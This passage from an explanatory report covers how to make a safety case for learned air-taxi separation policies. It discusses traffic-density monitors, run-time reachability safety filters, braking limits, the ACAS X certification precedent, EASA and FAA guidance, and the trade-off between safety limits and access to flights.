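Counting the aircraft close ahead of each air taxi would give better warning than counting those that have passed a merge in the last 200 seconds. The merge count shows a surge only after the aircraft have arrived, and it can stay constant while the traffic slows down and bunches up. At seven evenly spaced flights per 200 seconds and full speed, an air taxi has on average 1.5 others within 1,500 metres ahead of it on the same route. If the stream slows to 10 knots and the flow stays the same, the average rises to about ten. The network already receives this information, so a monitor could compare the count with the range that occurred in testing.

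Responding once traffic exceeds the limit is harder. If departures stopped, the last aircraft on the 9-kilometre routes would still take more than four minutes to land. Switching to a simpler separation method could make matters worse. At every capacity above 7, Chen and colleagues' rules had far more estimated collisions than the learned policy, so aircraft on this network would be safer under the learned policy, even beyond its limit, than under the rules. A useful fallback would have to thin out the traffic, for example by sending some aircraft to another altitude or to a reserved place where they can land or wait.

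The safety case must also establish which instruction an aircraft follows when two layers give conflicting ones. In 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany after the pilots of one followed a controller's instruction that conflicted with their TCAS advisory. According to the 2025 review, pilots must now give collision avoidance priority, and controllers must stop giving separation guidance to an aircraft once they know it is responding to a collision avoidance advisory. A learned policy would need a similar rule, and tests in which one aircraft suddenly stops following the policy's advisories because collision avoidance has taken over.

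### A filter between the policy and the aircraft

A run-time safety filter checks each instruction before the aircraft carries it out and changes it only if it would be unsafe. Aloor and colleagues suggest pairing their learned corridor policy with a filter of this kind. The one they developed in separate work uses Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a method for calculating which situations an aircraft can still get out of safely. In simplified form, the filter works with a value

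V = the smallest future distance that the aircraft can still guarantee − the required separation

The guaranteed distance assumes that the aircraft makes its best possible manoeuvres and the other aircraft makes the worst ones the model allows. The filter lets the policy's instruction through while V is well above zero. As V approaches zero, the filter replaces that instruction with the manoeuvre that best preserves the remaining distance.

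The safety case would then depend mainly on the filter, which doesn't rely on anything the network has learned. A mistake by the policy would mostly cause delay. But the filter's guarantee holds only while its assumptions do. The computation needed for reachability analysis grows rapidly with the number of aircraft, so designers often treat aircraft in pairs. In dense traffic, a manoeuvre that keeps an aircraft safely away from one neighbour may bring it too close to another. A density limit would still help keep such situations rare.

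How hard an aircraft can brake also limits how late the filter can step in. Suppose an air taxi at full speed is catching up with one at minimum speed. If it slowed by 5 knots every 4 seconds, as the learned policy does, it would close about 700 metres before their speeds matched. At the simulator's maximum deceleration of 3.5 metres per second squared, it would close only about 140 metres, so a filter could wait much longer before stepping in. However, Katz and colleagues (2022) chose only about 0.6 metres per second squared for their speed advisories, because of passenger comfort and aircraft performance, and the learned policy already slows at about that rate. A filter limited to the same rate would have to step in almost as early as the policy, or else turn or climb.

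### What regulators ask for, and what is in service

ACAS X is a useful precedent because it replaced written rules with an optimised table of numbers. No learned separation policy has gone through anything like its testing and review. According to the 2025 review, its developers spent 15 months alternating between simulation and adjustments. For ACAS Xa, the version for airliners, they flew 279 scripted encounters and then ran a nine-month evaluation in ordinary operations across the United States, which showed that it needed further changes. Standards committees examined the results, often with independent evaluations. The system also broadcasts every advisory that tells a pilot to manoeuvre, so regulators can look for problems after it enters service.

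Katz and colleagues conclude that neural networks will need new certification processes. In its 2024 guidance for some machine learning systems, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks applicants to define an operational design domain and to monitor whether a system's inputs stay within the range and distribution for which they have shown that it works. A density monitor would meet part of that requirement. But the guidance only covers systems that assist or work with people, so it does not cover a policy that separates aircraft without human supervision.

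The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) also published a roadmap for AI safety assurance in 2024. It sets out principles instead of detailed requirements, distinguishes systems that are fixed after training from those that continue to learn in service, and favours starting with lower-risk uses. The policies in the air taxi and Delft studies are fixed after training. For drones, the FAA's 2025 proposal for Part 108 included a companion, Part 146, under which the FAA would certify companies that provide automated traffic services. These services include checking before take-off that planned flights do not conflict, and checking in flight that drones keep to their plans. Such a company could also enforce a density limit, but it would need data on all the traffic at a bottleneck.

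The FAA's main AI programme of 2026 deals with traffic flow, not with keeping individual aircraft apart. In June, the agency chose Air Space Intelligence to build a system called SMART under a 12-year, $875 million contract (Pope, 2026, *FAA picks ASI for $875M airspace system*). *FAA Picks ASI For Air Traffic Management Software* (Ryan, 2026) describes SMART and a second system in the contract as tools for managing flow before delays form. Washington-area airports were the first to use SMART, in September. It draws on 200 streams of flight data to predict traffic and find potential conflicts in advance (Graham, 2026, *DC-area airports first to deploy AI tool for airspace management*). Critics argue that it won't solve the larger problems of air traffic control (Rose, 2026, *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace*).

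SMART is therefore closer to preconditioning than to a tactical separation policy. There is no indication that it is meant to prepare traffic for a learned policy, and no such policy appears to be in service. NASA's own work was at an early stage in March 2025, when Yarramreddy and colleagues reported preliminary results from 150 simulated conflicts, each between two drones. The drones could resolve conflicts only by turning, and the tests did not cover dense traffic.

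### Safety at the expense of access

A density limit improves safety partly by reducing the number of flights. When demand stays high, some passengers wait and others cannot fly. If places go to whoever asks first, or to operators that already hold them, the limit can also keep new companies out. A very cautious regulator could meet almost any safety target by setting the limit close to zero, but this would mean waits like the 43 minutes in the air taxi study with one flight per window.

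The main reply is that a better policy raises the limit. The learned policy's measured limit was seven flights per window, compared with four for the rules. The advantage remains if the operator adds a margin. With 60-second arrival errors, a planned limit of 5 would leave about 4% of windows above the learned policy's measured limit. For the rules, a planned limit of 3 would leave about 8% of windows above their measured limit, and a planned limit of 2 would leave about 0.4%. At these planned limits, the learned policy would handle 90 flights an hour, compared with 36 to 54 under the rules.

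This reply works only if the higher limit is as well supported as the lower one. A regulator can read a set of rules and predict much of how they will work, whereas the case for a neural network depends more on testing. An operator might therefore start with a low limit and raise it as evidence from simulation and flight accumulates. Every retrained network would need its own measurements before it could use the higher limit.
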